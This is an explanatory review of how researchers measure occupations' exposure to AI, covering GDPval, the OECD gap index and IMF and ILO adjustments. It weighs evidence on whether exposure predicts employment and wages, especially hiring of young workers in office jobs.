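OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares a model's work with a professional's. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, favoring those with the highest total pay among jobs done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

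Other experts in the same occupation ranked the human's and the models' work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which. They rated work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, while Claude did better on layout and formatting. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognizable styles and Grok's output sometimes included its name. Two graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the ratings also depended a good deal on taste.

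These scores are from 2025 models. OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly on the benchmark, so 47.6% is best read as a lower bound on what AI can do in 2026.

GDPval tests premise 3 much more directly than an exposure label does, because an expert has compared the model's work with another professional's. But it covers only self-contained tasks, leaving out physical work, conversations with colleagues or clients, proprietary software and anything that depends heavily on unwritten know-how. The prompt also supplies the full context, and the models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues supplied less. A professional has already found and formulated the problem, a skill that appears only at the upper levels of the OECD's problem-solving scale. A model could therefore match experts on every task in the benchmark and still be unable to do their jobs.

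### Why the rankings disagree about lawyers and cooks

Exposure measures often agree across the whole economy. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between Felten's ability-based index and GPT-4's task labels, though both use O*NET and so are not independent. A review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that the measures converge on high-wage jobs. In the Copilot data, however, the correlation between exposure and wages is only 0.13 after weighting by employment.

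Much of the agreement between indices comes from ranking physical work below desk work. Two indices that put dishwashers at the bottom and analysts near the top will correlate well even if they order the desk jobs quite differently. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) rated tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying a task and receiving a score. Their index has a correlation of 0.91 with β across all tasks, but only 0.38 when physical tasks are removed. With the human version of β, removing physical tasks lowers the correlation from 0.85 to −0.10.

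Some of that disagreement is deliberate. For example, an LLM saves an editor time, which raises β, but editing is hard to train on because a computer cannot easily score it. Still, a high correlation across all jobs is poor evidence that two measures agree about office workers, the subject of most forecasts.

The OECD's gap index departs from the task measures in another way. It puts production and food preparation close to AI's current abilities and legal work far from them:

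| Occupations | OECD gap | β, human labels | Copilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 5.8 | 0.43, average for jobs needing the most preparation, including lawyers | 0.17 for lawyers and judges; 0.06 for legal support |
| Production | 2.0 | Low for manufacturing industries | 0.04 to 0.12; 0.25 for supervisors |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 | 0.06, average for jobs needing the least preparation, including food preparation workers | 0.12 to 0.20 |

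Lawyers are far more exposed than kitchen staff as measured by β, but the two groups' Copilot scores are nearly the same. Waiters, at 0.20, even have a slightly higher Copilot score than lawyers, probably because they spend much of their time giving people information. Unlike the OECD's index, though, neither task measure places cooks and factory workers close to office clerks.

The reason is that the task measures count the tasks AI can help with, while the gap index counts every ability AI still lacks. An LLM can speed up a lawyer's research and drafting, which is enough for a high β. But the lawyer must also negotiate and exercise judgment, which keeps the gap wide however fast the drafting gets. A kitchen assistant needs only modest levels of most abilities, so the gap is small, but an LLM cannot do physical tasks such as washing pans. The OECD's ratings also cover robots, which the LLM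 measures leave out.

A lawyer's scores therefore suggest that AI could help lawyers without replacing them. The two approaches agree on clerical work. Office and administrative support has the smallest OECD gap, and Anthropic calculates from the 2023 labels that LLMs could in theory perform 90% of its tasks. GPT-4 gave correspondence clerks, who answer letters, a β of 0.95.

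## Does exposure predict employment and wages?

Both approaches rate office clerks as highly exposed. Premise 4 concerns how many clerks employers will want as a result, when, and at what pay.

### Why equal exposure can have opposite effects

Suppose AI cuts the labor needed to translate a page by 30%, and the price of a page also falls by 30%. The effect on translators depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant,

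employment after / employment before = 0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 0.7^(1−ε)

The first 0.7 is the fraction of the original labor each page still needs, and 0.7^(−ε) is the factor by which page sales grow. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by about 20% and employment falls by 16%. With an elasticity of 2, sales double and employment rises by 43%.

The calculation assumes that labor is the only cost, that competition passes the whole saving on to customers, that wages and incomes stay the same, and that the AI itself is free. Relaxing just the first assumption changes the answer a great deal. If labor is half the cost of a page and the other costs stay the same, the price falls by only 15%:

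| Demand elasticity | Employment change, labor is the whole cost | Employment change, labor is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −24% |
| 1 | 0% | −18% |
| 2 | +43% | −3% |

An exposure score contains none of this information. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) includes a similar tension in its model of firms that adopt AI. In the model, adoption affects productivity across the whole firm and separately changes the tasks of each type of worker.

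Wages may not move in the same direction as employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites David Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that the effect depends on which tasks a technology automates. An occupation that loses its easy tasks may employ fewer people at higher wages, because the remaining work requires more expertise, while one that loses its expert tasks may see wages fall.

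### Two attempts to separate help from replacement

For the International Monetary Fund's adjustment of Felten's index, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, reduced an occupation's exposure when its circumstances seemed likely to keep a person in charge:

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

AIOE is Felten's score, θ is the occupation's potential for complementarity, and θ_min is the lowest θ of any occupation. θ is based on the education and training the job requires and on O*NET's descriptions of its working conditions, such as how serious a mistake would be, how freely the worker makes decisions and how much face-to-face contact the job involves.

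In an invented example, a judge and a clerk both have an exposure of 0.8, and θ_min is 0.4. θ is 0.8 for the judge and 0.45 for the clerk, so the judge's adjusted exposure is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the clerk's is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The judge's θ is higher because, although AI can draft for both, a society is more likely to insist on a human judge than a human clerk.

In the IMF's *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 40% of world employment is in occupations highly exposed to AI. In advanced economies the share is 60%, made up of 27% of employment in exposed occupations with high complementarity to AI and 33% in those with low complementarity. The cut-offs for high exposure and high complementarity are both medians across occupations, so half of all occupations would count as highly exposed regardless of how capable AI was. Cazzaniga and colleagues also assume that serious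 consequences of error and long training will protect workers. This is plausible for judges, but they did not test it against employment data.

The International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2023) examined how exposure varies among the tasks within a job. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond had GPT-4 score each task from 0 to 1, then calculated the average and spread for each occupation. They classed a job whose tasks all score about 0.7 as having potential for automation. A job with half its tasks at 0.1 and half at 0.7 has a lower average and a wide spread, so they classed it as having potential for augmentation, meaning that AI helps with some tasks while the worker keeps the rest. By this method, 2.3% of world employment had potential for automation and 13% for augmentation.

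The ILO's refined 2025 index added ratings from workers and experts and sorted exposed jobs into four grades. It put a quarter of the world's workers in occupations with some exposure and 3.3% in the top grade, where task scores are high on average and vary little. Both versions of the index assume that low-scoring tasks help keep a worker employed. But an employer could combine the remaining tasks of two half-automated jobs into one job and lay off a worker, and the spread of task scores cannot rule that out.

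### Young workers in the payroll data

The best-known evidence since 2022 comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by GPT-4's β scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap reflects growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

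Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) had tested five exposure measures on national data and found no sign that AI was putting exposed workers out of work. That result is compatible with a gap among younger workers, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample.

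The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs did not leave at a higher rate. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations to separate automation from complementary use. Where automated use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower, holding complementary and total use constant. Complementary use had no significant relationship with their employment and a small positive one with employment of workers over 40. The IMF and the ILO drew the same distinction by assumption, and these results show that it is related to employment, at least for young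 workers.

### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used American unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) pointed to interest rates, which began rising in March of that year, as an explanation. If either paper is right, exposure scores may be identifying the kind of office job that would have had a few bad years even without AI.

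Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before ChatGPT but argue that a return to normal cannot explain the decline after its release. In their data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment in exposed jobs below its 2018–19 level.

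Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the estimate at 18 points. Some occupations, such as those in construction, are very sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI. The control relies on rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected goods industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. The gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, which is a better argument against rates as the explanation.

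Education is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate to 9 points and leaves it barely significant. The lower figure is the right one if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt young people in graduate jobs. But AI may be good at exactly what formal education teaches, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect.

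The size of the decline may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was nearly the same in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. The sources differed most in education, health and public administration, where the Census Bureau's changes to the survey's weights may explain some of the difference.

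Data from before 2022 further weaken the AI explanation. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) scored O*NET tasks by whether the worker produces a first version of something or judges whether it is right. White-collar occupations where workers do more of the producing have grown more slowly in every period examined since 2012, with no break in the pattern after 2022. An index that happens to pick out such jobs would also have "predicted" slow growth in the 2010s. Gan did find that the relationship between β and employment was more negative in 2022–25 than in 2019–22, but the earlier period includes the pandemic.

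### Combining capability with use

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic tried to improve the prediction by counting only tasks for which people had begun to use AI. Their "observed exposure" measure includes a task if an LLM could in theory speed it up and if people use Claude for it often enough at work. Automated use gets full weight and assistance gets half. A job's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. For example, a job with 40% of its hours in tasks people automate with Claude, 20% in tasks they do with its help, and the rest in tasks with too little use to count would score 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks, score zero.

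Each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure is associated with 0.6 points less employment growth in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024–34. β alone has no such relationship with projected growth. The result for observed exposure is mildly encouraging, but it is a correlation with a forecast, and the actual outcome will not be known until 2034. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the bureau's past projections added little predictive value beyond extending earlier trends.

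The score predicted actual outcomes less well. Unemployment had not risen significantly among the most exposed quarter of workers relative to workers with zero exposure, and the comparison could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result Anthropic calls barely significant. Some of them may instead have stayed in other jobs or gone back to school.

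Some evidence also supports combining exposure scores. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared existing scores with unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020. Individual scores did not predict unemployment risk or the rate at which people left jobs, but a combination of them had substantial predictive power. The scores may capture different technologies, which would explain why no single one was predictive. However, the records end before LLMs reached the public, and the best weighting of the scores may differ in the 2020s.

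### Testing rising capability against employment

The nearest thing to a direct test of premise 4 follows AI through four stages: machine learning before LLMs, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. For Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, three language models rated 99,157 subtasks at every stage. A task's exposure is

E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

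where A is the percentage of time AI could save, B is the share of the task it could complete alone, and C is the share where people keep an advantage because of physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment. Average exposure rose from about 12 at the first stage to 27, 36 and then 45.

Dominski and colleagues then asked whether occupations whose exposure rose more between the first and last stages did worse in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They compared the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, controlling for the age, education, sex, race and region of each occupation's workforce. One standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the distance from the average office job to the average computer job, went with these differences:

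- **All workers:** about 2% lower employment, not statistically significant.
- **Workers under 30:** about 8% fewer. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT gives less than 1%, also not significant.
- **Workers under 30 without a degree:** about 10% fewer. For young graduates the estimate is 3% and could easily be zero.

Average hourly pay rose by about 2% in the more exposed occupations because the remaining workforce was older and better educated. Pay did not rise for workers with the same characteristics, so a forecaster who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that AI was making these workers more valuable.

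Office and administrative support accounts for 42% of the estimated employment decline for workers under 30, with customer service representatives alone contributing about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations, which get more of the headlines, contribute 2%, even though their exposure rose most. The estimate compares more exposed jobs with less exposed ones, so part of it comes from young workers' employment holding up in healthcare and other work that AI had barely reached.

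Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that firms hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them. In their data, the link between AI and beginner hiring almost disappears once they account for remote work. When Dominski and colleagues control for both the level of remote work and its change, the 8% estimate falls to about 5% and becomes less certain.

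It is hard to tell from this design whether rising capability drove the decline, because each stage raised exposure in much the same jobs. The increase in exposure up to reasoning models and the increase up to agents have a correlation of 0.98 across occupations. A second test uses the dates when each stage reached the workplace and gives a decline of about 5% for workers under 30. The estimated decline is 3.5% before reasoning models arrived and 4.4% after, but these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish.

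### Explaining the past and predicting the future

These stage scores come from models run in 2026, so their ratings of 2023 AI cannot count as predictions made in 2023 and may reflect news of which jobs were shrinking. Dominski and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two older indices, GPT-4's task labels from March 2023 and a version of Felten's index from the same year. The estimated declines for workers under 30 were about 10% and 9%, at least as large as with their own scores.

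So a ranking from early 2023 did contain information about the next three years, though it was not a forecast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues came closer to one, although they say explicitly that they make no predictions. In August 2025 they described a 15% shortfall among young workers, which then grew to 19% in data that became available after they first wrote.

The ranking also leaves most of the variation in employment growth across occupations unexplained. In the regression for workers under 30, the rise in exposure and all the controls together account for 8% of it. Some of the rest is noise, because the survey reaches few young people in any one occupation. But the score would still have been little help in advising a 20-year-old on a particular career.

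### What happens when firms adopt AI

Danish records can show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI, which comparisons between occupations cannot. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen 11% further below trend than at non-adopters. The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time workers. Hiring fell 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% in others, while wages did not respond.

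Here exposure does predict where a firm cuts back, once the firm has adopted AI. A map of capabilities can estimate exposure but not which firms will adopt AI. Adopters may also have had other plans in 2023 that their earlier employment trends would not reveal. The effect was too small to show in total Danish employment because the shrinking firms employ too few people.

Most managers report even less of an effect. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

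In December 2026, the OECD's *The employment impact of AI* reported on employers and workers in 14 countries and found no widespread displacement. The OECD says the surveys covered more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 member countries. A Russian newspaper article on the results, Коммерсантъ's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), reports that 39% of employers using AI had added staff over the past year and 11% had cut staff. Among employers not using AI, 12% had cut staff. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so the 39% does not show that AI creates jobs.

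Among the employers who linked cuts to AI, 47% said beginners had been affected more than experienced staff. Hiring freezes (38%) were more common than layoffs (28%), and another 31% of these employers did both. This matches the American and Danish records of how firms adjust. Surveys may still understate the effect, because managers can count the people they dismissed more easily than those they would otherwise have hired.

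### The OECD's gap index remains untested

No published test of the OECD's gap index against employment or wages appears to exist. Dominski and colleagues cite it among measures designed to follow changing technology but do not include it in their regressions. The AI ratings behind the index date from November 2024, so researchers could use employment data from 2025 onward to test whether occupations with small gaps grew more slowly than β or years of schooling would predict.

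The American results give a rough idea of how well the index might predict employment. Young workers' employment fell most clearly in office and administrative support, which has the smallest gap. Computer occupations, which count as exposed on the index only after AI gains another level, contributed little to the decline. But food preparation and serving also has a small gap, and the number of young workers in food service held steady or grew. Robots may be able to do kitchen work within the OECD's time horizon, but over the three years to mid-2026 the task scores were a more accurate measure of kitchen workers' exposure than the index.
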